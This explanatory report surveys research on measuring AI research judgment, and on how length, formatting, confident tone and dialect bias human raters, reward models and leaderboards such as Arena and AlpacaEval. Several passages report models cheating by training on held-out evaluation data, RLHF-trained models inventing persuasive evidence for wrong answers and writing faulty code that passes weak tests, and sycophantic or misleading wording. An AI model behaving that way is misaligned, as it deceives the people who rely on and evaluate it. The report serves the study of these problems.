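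Jaffe and Sherburn found differences in method that might have counted against a model if experts had graded how it worked. The strongest human participants first measured how much results varied between repeats of the same run, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, and it bundled several training runs together, whereas people usually changed one thing at a time. Its multiplier was still 1.68 on the seven tasks it did not refuse, though the 95% interval, from 0.76 to 3.81, includes results worse than the experts'.

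Outcome scores also have problems. A model can cheat, and a third of the submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn disqualified came from models that had trained on data reserved for checking their progress. They found no cheating in the final submissions of the four current leading models. A clear measure of progress also makes research easier than it usually is. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring rule on four tasks, Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant.

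The best results on TASTE (60%) and TasteVal (a multiplier of 2.3) come from different models. Opus 5.5, which has the best TasteVal result, came out after the TASTE study. Three Anthropic models have results on both benchmarks.

| Model | Agreement on TASTE | Multiplier on TasteVal (95% interval) | TasteVal tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 54% | 0.14 (0.06 to 0.28) | 4 |
| Opus 4.8 | 55% | 0.84 (0.45 to 1.78) | 8 |
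| Opus 5 | 51% | 1.12 (0.64 to 1.85) | 4 |

Opus 5 was eight times as efficient as Opus 4.5 on the same four tasks, but its agreement with the TASTE researchers was no higher. Each TASTE score has a margin of error of about ten points, so the comparison could have missed a small improvement, but not a rise to the humans' 77%.

This doesn't show that TASTE's labels are wrong or that they measure only taste, because the two benchmarks test different skills. TasteVal gives the model a fixed problem and shows it each result before it chooses the next experiment, while TASTE tests judgments about which projects are worth doing. TASTE's human baseline is an estimate of how often one researcher's scores agree with another's, whereas TasteVal's is the best of at least two expert attempts at each task. Both samples are also small. TASTE's 92 pairs come from only 50 proposals, and multipliers on different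 TasteVal tasks often differ by a factor of ten or more.

Jaffe and Sherburn ran another test that is closer to TASTE's format but still has objective answers. They gave models written descriptions of 1,173 experiments, along with the earlier experiments and scores from the same run, and asked what score each would achieve. They measured error as the size of the miss relative to how much scores had been changing in that run. Repeating the previous score gives an error of 0.61, and random variation between runs makes it impossible to get below about 0.21. The models' errors have been falling, and the best models have closed about half of the gap between those two figures. Current models can therefore judge some experiments from a written description, at least when asked what will happen rather than whether the experiment is worth doing.

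## How style sways human judges, and how leaderboards adjust for it

To test human raters, researchers ask them to judge answers whose accuracy has been measured separately. They then check whether the ratings follow accuracy or something easier to notice, such as length, layout or confidence.

### Copying ChatGPT's manner

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained small open models on up to 150 million tokens (word fragments) of ChatGPT conversations, mostly ones users had posted online. About 70 crowdworkers then compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

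The imitators did much worse on Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia. The largest model scored 20% before the imitation training and 15% after it, while ChatGPT scored 31%. The training did change the style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original model did the same 13% of the time and the imitator 81%, close to the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%.

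The 70% includes ties. If 40% of comparisons end in a tie, two evenly matched models will each be "equal or better" 70% of the time, so the crowd may have seen the imitators as equal to ChatGPT, not better. The imitators also earned some of their ratings, because they stayed on task while the original models often failed to follow instructions. The study shows that a model can look about as good as ChatGPT to crowdworkers while scoring half as well on facts, but the crowdworkers' prompts were not the quiz questions, so we can't tell how often a rater chose a false answer over a true one.

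### Confident errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, directly measured how many errors raters miss. They gave several models hidden instructions to write either authoritatively or cautiously, and asked crowdworkers to mark factual errors in the answers, using Wikipedia or Google where needed. The researchers then checked 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates.

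| Tone of the answers | Crowd marked as factually wrong | Researchers marked as factually wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers marked the fewest errors in the assertive answers, which contained the most. The researchers' figures are rough, because 300 answers across five versions of the instructions is about 60 per version, so 24.6% is only about 14 wrong answers. The researchers also knew what they were testing for. But the crowdworkers themselves marked fewer errors as the tone became more confident, which is hard to explain if they were checking the facts.

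The crowdworkers may instead have formed a general impression of an answer and let it guide their other judgements. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them an answer to a different question. The workers rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they were also more likely to mark it as factually wrong, even though answering the wrong question doesn't make a statement false.

Later work suggests that this is hard to fix by changing what raters are asked. Wu and Aji (2025), in *Style Over Substance*, had crowdworkers, experts and LLM judges compare deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Scoring accuracy separately from other qualities made the LLM judges noticeably better at assessing it, but did not significantly improve the crowdworkers' judgements.

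Asking people to explain their choices may not help much either. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had people compare unfamiliar texts, then secretly swapped their recorded preferences. The participants failed to notice 91% of the swaps. Someone who doesn't notice that their choice has changed is unlikely to know how much the layout influenced it.

### Training a model on approval

Raters' weaknesses matter more once developers train a model to win their approval. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how this training affects correctness. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is training that uses a reward model's scores. In one task, a model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it and wrote an argument for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Thirty-five people had three minutes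 to judge each argument, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program.

After the training, people approved 6 to 9 percentage points more of the model's answers about the stories and 14 points more of its programs, but correctness barely changed. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, people accepted 41% to 47% of its answers before and 65% to 70% after. For programs, acceptance rose from 30% to 48%. The trained model invented more convincing evidence for its wrong answers, and its faulty programs often passed every test that the students wrote.

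The result for the stories has not held up well. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports that the reward model was not given the stories, so it could reward an argument only for how convincing it sounded. The code also cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens before giving it to the model during training, and the remaining text lacked the information needed to answer 86% to 88% of the questions. In the setting the critics re-examined, the model's accuracy was about 52% before training and 50% after, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two options.

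Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran that setting with a newer model that could reason before answering, and gave it and the reward model the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, so the missing text explains most of the failure to learn. They did not repeat the human study, so the model could still have become more persuasive when it is wrong.

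*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original researchers, who say that many companies also cut long texts to save computing power and that real raters don't have time to check long documents. The second point is somewhat persuasive, but it means the experiment is evidence about training in which neither the model nor the reward model can check the facts, and ordinary training often allows some checking.

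The programming result holds up better. The code cut off about a third of the task descriptions, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The main limitation is that the model earned its reward by passing the two easiest tests for each task, not from people's ratings. Wen and colleagues chose those tests because their raters relied on similarly simple ones.

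*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides separate evidence that approval can rise while honesty falls. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top satisfaction rating, a reported increase of 48%. Misleading language also became more common. On a test of political neutrality, for example, weasel words increased by 9.8% and unverified claims by 4.2%. These figures measure misleading wording, not how many false answers people accepted.

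### Adding style to the Bradley–Terry model

Leaderboards that rely on votes can't check the accuracy of most answers, but they can measure length and formatting. The best-known adjustment comes from Chatbot Arena, the voting website that became LMArena and is now called Arena. Its creators describe the method in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). They add terms for style to the Bradley–Terry model:

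$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \dots + \gamma_4 z_4)}}$$

Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the two models' strengths. Each $z$ is a difference in style between the two answers, and each $\gamma$ is the effect of that difference on the vote. The four style features are length and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. For each feature $f$,

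$$z = \text{rescaled } \frac{f_A - f_B}{f_A + f_B}.$$

Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative to the answers' combined length. A 40-token answer against a 20-token one gives 0.33 before rescaling, while 520 tokens against 500 gives only 0.02.

The regression can separate style from strength because a model's answers vary in length. If models tend to win more often when their answers are longer than usual for them, the regression attributes the extra wins to length.

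Suppose model A usually writes 600 tokens and model B 300, and that this difference equals one unit of $z$ after rescaling. A wins 53% of their votes, which is a lead of ln(0.53/0.47), or 0.12, in the exponent. LMSYS estimated the length coefficient at 0.249. If formatting is equal, the difference in strength is 0.12 − 0.249 = −0.129, so A ranks below B after the adjustment and would win only about 47% of votes if both wrote answers of the same length.

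The length term is large enough to matter on a crowded leaderboard. Its value of 0.249 equals about 43 points on the usual Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. In an example published with *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's open ranking code, six models near the top are within 13 points of one another.

Formatting had much smaller effects, with coefficients of 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because long answers tend to contain more lists.

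### How far the rankings moved

LMSYS published the ranks of 20 models before and after the adjustment. On average they moved by 2.9 places, though the top three stayed where they were. These are some of the changes, including those for a separate ranking on difficult prompts:

| Model | All prompts | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
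| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o mini swapped order in both rankings. Several models shared a rank, so a small change in score could move a model several places.

Arena later extended the method to emoji and tone, using a language model to classify each answer's tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. After the adjustment, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell, while the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose. But users sometimes ask for a particular tone. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which Arena attributes to requests such as "Roast me".

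The Llama 4 case shows why developers might tune a model's style for votes. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena released more than 2,000 of its comparisons and added the public version to the site.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval is a leaderboard on which an LLM judge compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. The score is the model's win rate, which developers could raise by making its answers longer. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) estimates what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length.

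*RainbowPO* (2024) explains that the method fits a regression for each model that predicts the judge's preference from the instruction, the model and the difference in length. In simplified form,

$$P(\text{model beats baseline on } x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta + \phi \tanh(d_x/s) + h_x)}}.$$

In this formula, $\theta$ is the model's strength relative to the baseline, $h_x$ adjusts for the instruction, $d_x$ is the difference in length, and $s$ is the typical size of such differences. The tanh function levels off, so a huge difference in length counts for only a little more than a large one. To get the adjusted win rate, the method sets $d_x$ to zero for every instruction and averages the predictions.

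Suppose model A beats the baseline 55% of the time with answers longer by $s$, and model B wins 50% of the time with answers of the baseline's length. If we ignore the differences between instructions, A's win rate corresponds to a lead of 0.20 on the exponent's scale. With $\phi$ at 0.6, length contributes 0.6 × tanh(1), or 0.46. Subtracting that puts A at −0.26 and lowers its win rate to 44%, below B's, which stays at 50%.

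The length adjustment raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98, which suggests that the LLM judge favored long answers more than Arena's voters did. This is weaker support for the adjustment than it may seem, because Arena had not yet adjusted its own ranking for style. Its ranking therefore still reflected voters' preference for long answers.

Developers can still influence the adjusted score. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) told one model to write at different lengths, and the model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29%. Changing an answer's length usually changes its content too, so a formula that only sets the length difference to zero can't remove every effect of the instruction.

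### What Arena does now

Arena's *FAQ* says Arena still uses the Bradley–Terry model with terms for style, and counts only votes cast before users learn the models' names. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, a third-party tracker, lists the style-controlled ranking as the default view for text in late October 2026. Arena now also shows a "rank spread" for each model, the range of ranks it could hold given the margins of error in its score and the other models' scores. Scale AI uses a similar regression for SEAL Showdown, with an extra term for how long an answer takes to load.

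Arena doesn't apply the same adjustment everywhere. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena made the plain Bradley–Terry model the default for its search leaderboard in August 2025, after noticing that style had different effects there than in ordinary chat.

In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from comparisons it inserts into users' existing chats, and found two more biases. Users favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena added a term to adjust for each bias. The second may be another reward for resemblance, if users like an answer that sounds like the ones before it.

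Arena launched a separate leaderboard in June 2026 for agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. It uses signs of how a session went, such as whether the user downloaded the resulting file, expressed disapproval or had to try again. These signs depend less on how an answer reads, but a user can download a file without noticing that it contains a mistake.

### When length is part of the answer

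A longer answer may be longer because it is better. Suppose voters judge an explanation only by how many relevant causes it covers. Thorough answers will win more often, and they will also be longer on average. The regression has no term for thoroughness, so it will give length a positive coefficient and lower the scores of models that write thorough answers. LMSYS acknowledges this problem and gives the example of a chain of reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and more accurate.

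The main reply is that the raw ranking estimates which model voters prefer as it is, while the adjusted ranking estimates which they would prefer if length and formatting were equal. A user who wants the most popular chatbot can reasonably use the raw ranking. The adjusted ranking is more useful to someone who suspects that a developer has made answers longer to win votes, which is much easier than making them more accurate.

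This is a reason to publish the adjusted ranking, but it doesn't show how much of the 0.249 is undeserved. The studies of raters suggest that some of it is, since people give credit for presentation that they would withhold if they noticed the errors. If length is partly a sign of quality and partly a distraction, a fair comparison of two models lies somewhere between the raw and length-adjusted results. The dispute over length matters for a pair only when those results favor different models, as with models A and B. Votes and word counts alone can't settle such cases, which is why LMSYS proposed randomized trials.

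### Errors that voters share

Neither adjustment can correct a factual mistake that most voters make, because neither regression has a term for whether an answer is true. Suppose two answers of the same length and formatting explain why summer is warmer. One says that the Earth is closer to the sun, the other that its axis is tilted, and 60% of voters choose the first. Every style difference is zero, so the whole lead, ln(0.6/0.4) or about 0.41, counts toward the estimated strength of the model that gave the wrong answer. That is more than the 0.249 that A gained from answers twice as long as B's.

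The adjustment can make the error worse. The correct explanation may take more words, since it has to cover how the tilt changes the angle of sunlight and the length of the day. If that answer is one unit longer and voters split evenly, the adjusted model predicts it would win only 44% of votes at equal length. The model that gave the wrong explanation then ranks higher, although the two tied in the raw votes.

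## Experiments that change an answer's style or dialect and keep its content

A regression on votes can't show whether long answers win because voters like length or because long answers tend to be more thorough. An experimenter can separate these explanations by writing a second version of an answer that differs only in length and checking whether its score changes. Most experiments of this kind test reward models, which can score thousands of pairs for little money.

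### Scoring two versions of one answer

Suppose the rewritten versions are bulleted lists with the same facts. If $r(x, y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to question $x$, the gap for pair $i$ is

$$g_i = r(x_i, y_i^{\text{list}}) - r(x_i, y_i^{\text{prose}}).$$

If lists don't affect the score, the gaps should average zero. A paired t-test divides the average gap by its standard error. With 100 pairs, an average gap of 0.3 points and a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error is 0.15 and t is 2.0, just large enough to be statistically significant.

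Reward models use different scales, so researchers often divide the average gap by the standard deviation of the gaps to get an effect size. In this example the effect size is 0.2, which means the list scores higher in about 58% of pairs if the gaps follow a bell curve. The average can be near zero even when the feature matters, since a reward model might score lists higher in answers to practical questions and lower in answers about poetry.

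### When a rewrite changes more than it should

The difference in score between an answer and its rewrite measures the effect of the intended change only if the rewriter, usually a language model, changes nothing else. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to change only whether each review began with one. GPT-4o also corrected the typos. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, which made it look as if beginning with a vowel had lowered the score by two points.

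To solve this, the researchers rewrite the text a second time to restore the original feature, then compare the two rewrites instead of comparing the first with the original text. In the example, the second rewrite begins with a vowel again but has no typos. It scores −5.6, the same as the first rewrite, so the false effect disappears. The method gives the right average if the rewriter makes the same kinds of accidental change in both directions and those changes affect the score equally with and without the feature.

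These conditions are harder to meet for length, because a rewriter may add facts when it lengthens an answer and drop some when it shortens one, and those changes do not cancel out. Even so, Reber and colleagues found much smaller effects of length when they rewrote answers than when they compared the long and short answers already in a dataset. They conclude that much of the "length bias" reported for reward models may result from such comparisons.

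Researchers can also test a feature in both directions. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used language models to propose reasons why a reward model had scored one answer above another, then added the supposed advantage to the lower-scoring answer and removed it from the higher-scoring one. Only 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's explanations passed both tests, so a plausible explanation of a reward model's scores is weak evidence until someone tests it.

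*BiasReducer* (2026) avoids rewriting by collecting 1,000 real pairs from Arena in which voters chose the shorter answer. The rejected answer was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. But the two answers still differ in content, and the pairs include only cases where voters went against their average taste for length. A reward model that exactly shared that taste would do badly on them.

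### Padding, jargon and vagueness

Researchers can also show the rewritten pairs to people, who should also notice if a rewrite accidentally improved the content. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) did this for five features: length, list formatting, technical jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). For each feature, GPT-4o used the double-rewrite method to write pairs of answers to 100 questions. In one jargon example, a remark about healthy blood pressure became one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". Four reward models scored each pair, and three people chose the version they preferred.

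The reward models scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs, whereas the human majority preferred it in 33.7%. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. The models favoured lists in 89.5% of pairs, and people favoured them about as often.

The models chose the jargon version slightly less than half the time, so they didn't favor jargon, but they lacked the human dislike of it. They disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the jargon pairs. A program that picked the jargon version at random 47.5% of the time would have disagreed on about 49%, so the models predicted people's choices on this feature no better than chance.

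The human majorities were not very stable either. The reported agreement on length implies that all three people agreed on only about one in six of the pairs with a clear majority, so the majority among three other people would often have been different. For vagueness, the three judges were the researchers, who knew what they were testing.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the same features in 2,500 pairs from the dataset used to train all four reward models. When only one answer in a pair was a list, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

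That 54.4% is far above the 20.9% for the rewritten pairs. Different people judged the two sets, which may explain some of the difference. But jargon in ordinary answers often accompanies expertise, and annotators may have preferred the expertise. Jargon and approval then go together in the training data, so a reward model trained on ordinary answers can learn not to penalize jargon that its labellers would have disliked on its own. A style effect in a reward model therefore doesn't prove that the annotators had the same preference.

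The three LLM judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested preferred the sycophantic version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people preferred it in about 50%. The reward models were close to the human rate.

### Retraining on rewritten answers

To reduce these effects, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature and added the feature to the rejected answer, leaving the chosen answer and the preference label unchanged. They then trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature, sometimes mixed with ordinary pairs. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

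| Feature | Change in how often the models chose it | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Lists | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

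Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and nearly all of the improvement was in vagueness and jargon. Scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, hardly changed.

The results for lists suggest a flaw in the method. Because the added feature always appears in the losing answer, the training teaches the model to penalize the feature, when the aim is for the model to ignore it. The models had chosen lists about as often as people did, so training them to choose lists less often could only move them away from human preferences. He and colleagues used a similar method on three other reward models, but with features their system had discovered. They also checked that the chosen answer was still better after each rewrite.

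### Biases in stronger reward models

The reward models that Bharadwaj's team tested are older, and newer ones handle formatting much better. The hard part of the RM-Bench test uses pairs in which the better answer has the plainer style. According to *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), two of the older models picked the better answer 49.3% and 42.1% of the time, no better than guessing. A newer model built on the same language model as the first scored 86.5%.

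*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested that newer model, three other recent ones and an older one based on DeBERTa, a small language model. Its length test used school mathematics problems, whose answers could be checked. Each problem had an incorrect solution of about 184 words, a correct one of about 171 and a padded correct one of about 477. A reward model that ignores length should rank the padded solution above the incorrect one as often as it ranks the shorter correct solution above it.

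The DeBERTa model favoured padding, as expected. But several of the newer models were more likely to rank a wrong solution above a correct one when the correct one was padded. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers and seem to have overcorrected.

A phrase expressing doubt had a larger effect. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer, the models' accuracy at ranking it above wrong answers fell by an average of 22.6%. All five models also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was stated with doubt. The crowdworkers made a similar mistake when they found the fewest errors in assertive answers, but this experiment can't show whether the reward models learned it from people.

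The other tests changed the question or the order of the options. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the models gave that answer on 24% to 63% of the questions they otherwise got right. Moving the correct option to a different place in a list changed accuracy by 2% to 28%.

### Familiar model styles

Fein and colleagues also asked whether reward models favour text that resembles a particular language model's writing. A language model assigns a probability to every word of a text, so one can measure how predictable an answer is to it. The researchers calculated this for ten language models on 4,800 answers. To isolate a model's own style from text that is easy to predict in general, they subtracted the median predictability for the other models:

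$$\Delta s_m = s_m - \operatorname{median}(s_{\text{other models}}).$$

Here $s_m$ is the answer's average log-probability per byte under model $m$. A high $\Delta s_m$ means the answer is unusually probable under that model. The correlation between $\Delta s_m$ and the reward averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, and some pairings reached 0.2 to 0.4. Style is therefore associated with about 1% of the variance in reward ranks on average, and with 4% to 16% for those pairings. Some correlations were negative, so a reward model can penalise a familiar style as well as favour it.

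This evidence is correlational, unlike the tests of length and doubt, because nobody rewrote an answer in another model's style. Answers to which a strong model assigns high probability may also be better. The correlations also mix answers to different questions. If a reward model gives high scores to all answers about programming, and one language model assigns especially high probability to programming text, the scores and probabilities will correlate even if style never affects which answer wins. Whether LLM judges favour related models is a separate question about AI-written labels.

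### Subtracting a bias from the model

Fein and colleagues tried to remove biases without retraining. Before a reward model produces a score, it represents the text as a long list of numbers, $h$. The researchers averaged these lists over padded correct answers and over concise ones, and the difference between the averages gave them a direction $p$ that represents padding. They then subtracted the part of each new answer's representation that lies along it:

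$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p.$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the whole component. If an answer's component along $p$ is 3 and each unit adds 0.2 points, the correction lowers the score by 0.6 points.

The corrections reduced the length and doubt biases and, for three of the models, the position bias. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the standard test, fell from 70.1% to 69.3% with all the corrections together. The researchers also had each reward model pick the best of 64 solutions to mathematics problems not used to build the correction. The length correction raised the average accuracy of the selected solutions from 62.1% to 62.8%.

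The same technique can remove useful information. One test measured whether a reward model favoured a "high confidence" label on answers it ranked correctly and a "low confidence" label on the others. The full correction raised the relevant correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one model but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another. It also failed on sycophancy, because reducing agreement with users who were wrong caused other losses, such as less agreement with users who were right.

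Even a correction that passes such tests can push training towards another bias. In Lamparth, Fein and colleagues' *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), a small chatbot trained with a length penalty wrote shorter answers. It also became more confident and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Neither change occurred in the same training without the penalty.

Lamparth and colleagues explain that researchers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, but training leads the chatbot to write new answers that score well for other reasons. They reviewed 30 published corrections and found none with enough reported evidence to rule this out. They recommend that researchers check the length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness of the answers that the chatbot writes, or the reward model selects, after the correction.

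### Standard and African American English

Changing the dialect tests more directly whether reward models favour answers that sound like their labellers. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) used rule-based software to translate 1,843 RewardBench items from Standard English into African American English. For example, "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?" In the Standard English version, one reward model preferred a refusal, but in the translated version it preferred an answer that gave out a PIN.

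The 17 reward models they tested were on average 4 percentage points less accurate on the translated items, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models. The researchers also kept a question in African American English and varied the dialect of the reply. All 17 models gave higher scores to the Standard English reply, with effect sizes from 0.34 to 0.85.

The pattern changed when people wrote the texts. Mire and colleagues used 17 models to score 2,365 pairs of texts, most of which paired a tweet in African American English with a Standard English version written by a person. Six models favoured Standard English, nine favoured African American English, and two showed no significant difference.

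Awkward translations may partly explain the lower scores. Linguistics students who spoke the dialect rated one part of the translation system 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. A reward model that penalises awkward text would therefore give these translations lower scores regardless of how it scores the dialect itself. The RewardBench texts were originally in Standard English, whereas the tweets were originally in African American English. A model that favoured unaltered text would therefore prefer Standard English in RewardBench and African American English in the tweets. Translating each text into the other dialect and back, as in the double-rewrite method, would help test for this preference. The tweets are an imperfect comparison, though, because they are not answers and the models scored them with an empty question.

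Results can also depend on whether a model rates both versions together. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had language models rate the 2,019 tweet pairs that make up most of that human-written set. The models rated the African American English versions as less intelligent, polite and articulate, and the gap was larger when they rated the two versions side by side. Most reward models score each answer separately, so an LLM judge that compares two answers could show a stronger bias than a reward model.

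### A preference that changes with the task

In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) gave ten reward models reasoning problems in Standard and African American English, pairing both versions with the same correct answer. Eight models showed a significant average gap between the dialects, but for every model the higher-scoring dialect changed between tasks. Across the models, scores were higher for Standard English on algorithm problems (by 0.43 points) and for African American English on logic (0.08) and planning (0.14). The difference on mathematics was not significant. Effect sizes were at most 0.25, so one dialect scored higher in no more than about 60% of pairs.

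Which dialect scored higher also depended on the language model underlying the reward model. One developer's reward models scored Standard English higher by an average of 0.41 points when built on a base version of Llama, and African American English higher by an average of 0.19 points when built on an instruction-tuned version.

Yang also scored single words and word fragments as answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. Those found only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored higher than those found only in the Standard texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". These words differ in meaning as well as dialect, so this comparison is weak evidence of how dialect affects scores when the content stays the same.

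The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Yang changed only the dialect of the question, while Mire and colleagues also changed the replies. Adding five points to the score of every answer to one question leaves the Bradley–Terry model's predictions unchanged, so preference training does not determine how scores for different questions compare. Annotators did not choose between an answer to a Standard English question and an answer to its African American English version, so their preferences can't have directly set the gaps that Yang measured. Such gaps also don't affect which answer to a question scores highest, though they matter if a developer discards every answer below a fixed score.

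*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) tested four reward models on the same questions and answers in 23 languages, using professional human translations. English answers received the lowest average scores, and answers in languages with less text on the web tended to score higher. For one loaded question about free speech, a reward model gave a poor answer −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian, although it ranked the better answer first in both languages.

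### Annotators' dialect as an explanation

The evidence only partly fits a simple explanation of dialect bias, which is that most preference annotators write Standard English and prefer answers that sound like their own writing, and that reward models learn this preference. If so, reward models should penalise African American English consistently, whatever the task and whoever wrote the text. Standard English replies did score higher with all 17 models, but the results on human-written tweets were mixed. Yang's reversals and the low scores for English don't fit the explanation either, though they are weaker evidence because the question changed too.

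Reward models could lose accuracy on translated items even if annotators didn't dislike the dialect. Mire and colleagues found little African American English in the preference datasets used to train these reward models, and a model may be worse at judging text unlike its training data. Balancing the annotator pool would not fix that unless the new annotators also judged answers written in the dialect.

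None of these experiments recorded which dialect the annotators used. In a direct test, speakers of African American English and other annotators would label the same pairs, and researchers would train a reward model on each group's labels and compare the two models on natural replies in both dialects. Both models might still favour Standard English. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used their dialect as less trustworthy than one that used Standard English.

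## Whose opinions reward models favour, and where those opinions come from

A reward model can score any text, including answers to an opinion poll, so researchers can check whose views its scores favour. If the scores favour one group's views, that leaning may come from the annotators whose choices trained the model, or it may already have been present in the base model, the existing language model from which developers built the reward model.

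### Giving a reward model a survey

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, put survey questions to seven open reward models. The main set, OpinionQA, contains 493 questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans, with answers broken down by 60 demographic groups. Elle turned each question into a prompt and had the reward model score every answer option as a reply. A softmax function then turned the scores into shares that add up to one:

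$$D_M(c) = \frac{e^{r(q,c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{r(q,c')}}$$

Here $r(q,c)$ is the score for option $c$ on question $q$. With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry formula.

Suppose the options are "major problem", "minor problem" and "not a problem", and their scores are 1.1, 0.7 and 0. The model's shares are then 50%, 33% and 17%. Suppose a group of respondents split 30%, 40% and 30%. Elle compared such distributions using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much of one distribution would have to move, and how many steps along the scale, to match the other. If $F$ is the running total of the shares and $N$ the number of options, the match on one question is

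$$1 - \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\left|F_M(k) - F_G(k)\right|.$$

The running totals are 0.50 and 0.83 for the model and 0.30 and 0.70 for the group, so the distance is 0.33 and the match is 1 − 0.33/2, or 0.83. Elle averaged the match over all the questions. For the PRISM data, where the options have no natural order, Elle used the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how far each distribution is from the average of the two.

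How closely a reward model's opinions matched people's depended more on the model than on the group. On PRISM, the match with all respondents ranged from 0.732 to 0.930 across models. But the models tended to rank the groups in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 on OpinionQA. They agreed most about income groups (0.91) and hardly at all about citizens and non-citizens (0.05). Southerners with less formal education were matched best, and people with incomes under $30,000 also ranked well. Some religious groups and people at the political extremes ranked worst.

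Chatbots seem to lean the other way. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues found in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) that training on human feedback moved language models towards the opinions of liberal, richer and more educated people.

Elle's ranking may partly reflect how evenly each group's answers are spread. A reward model that scores all three options equally would match a group that split 30/40/30 at 0.97, but a group that split 80/15/5 at only 0.63. People at each political extreme presumably agree with one another more than members of most groups do, so a nearly indifferent model would match them badly. Ranking the groups against a model that scores every option equally would show how much of the pattern comes from the spread of answers.

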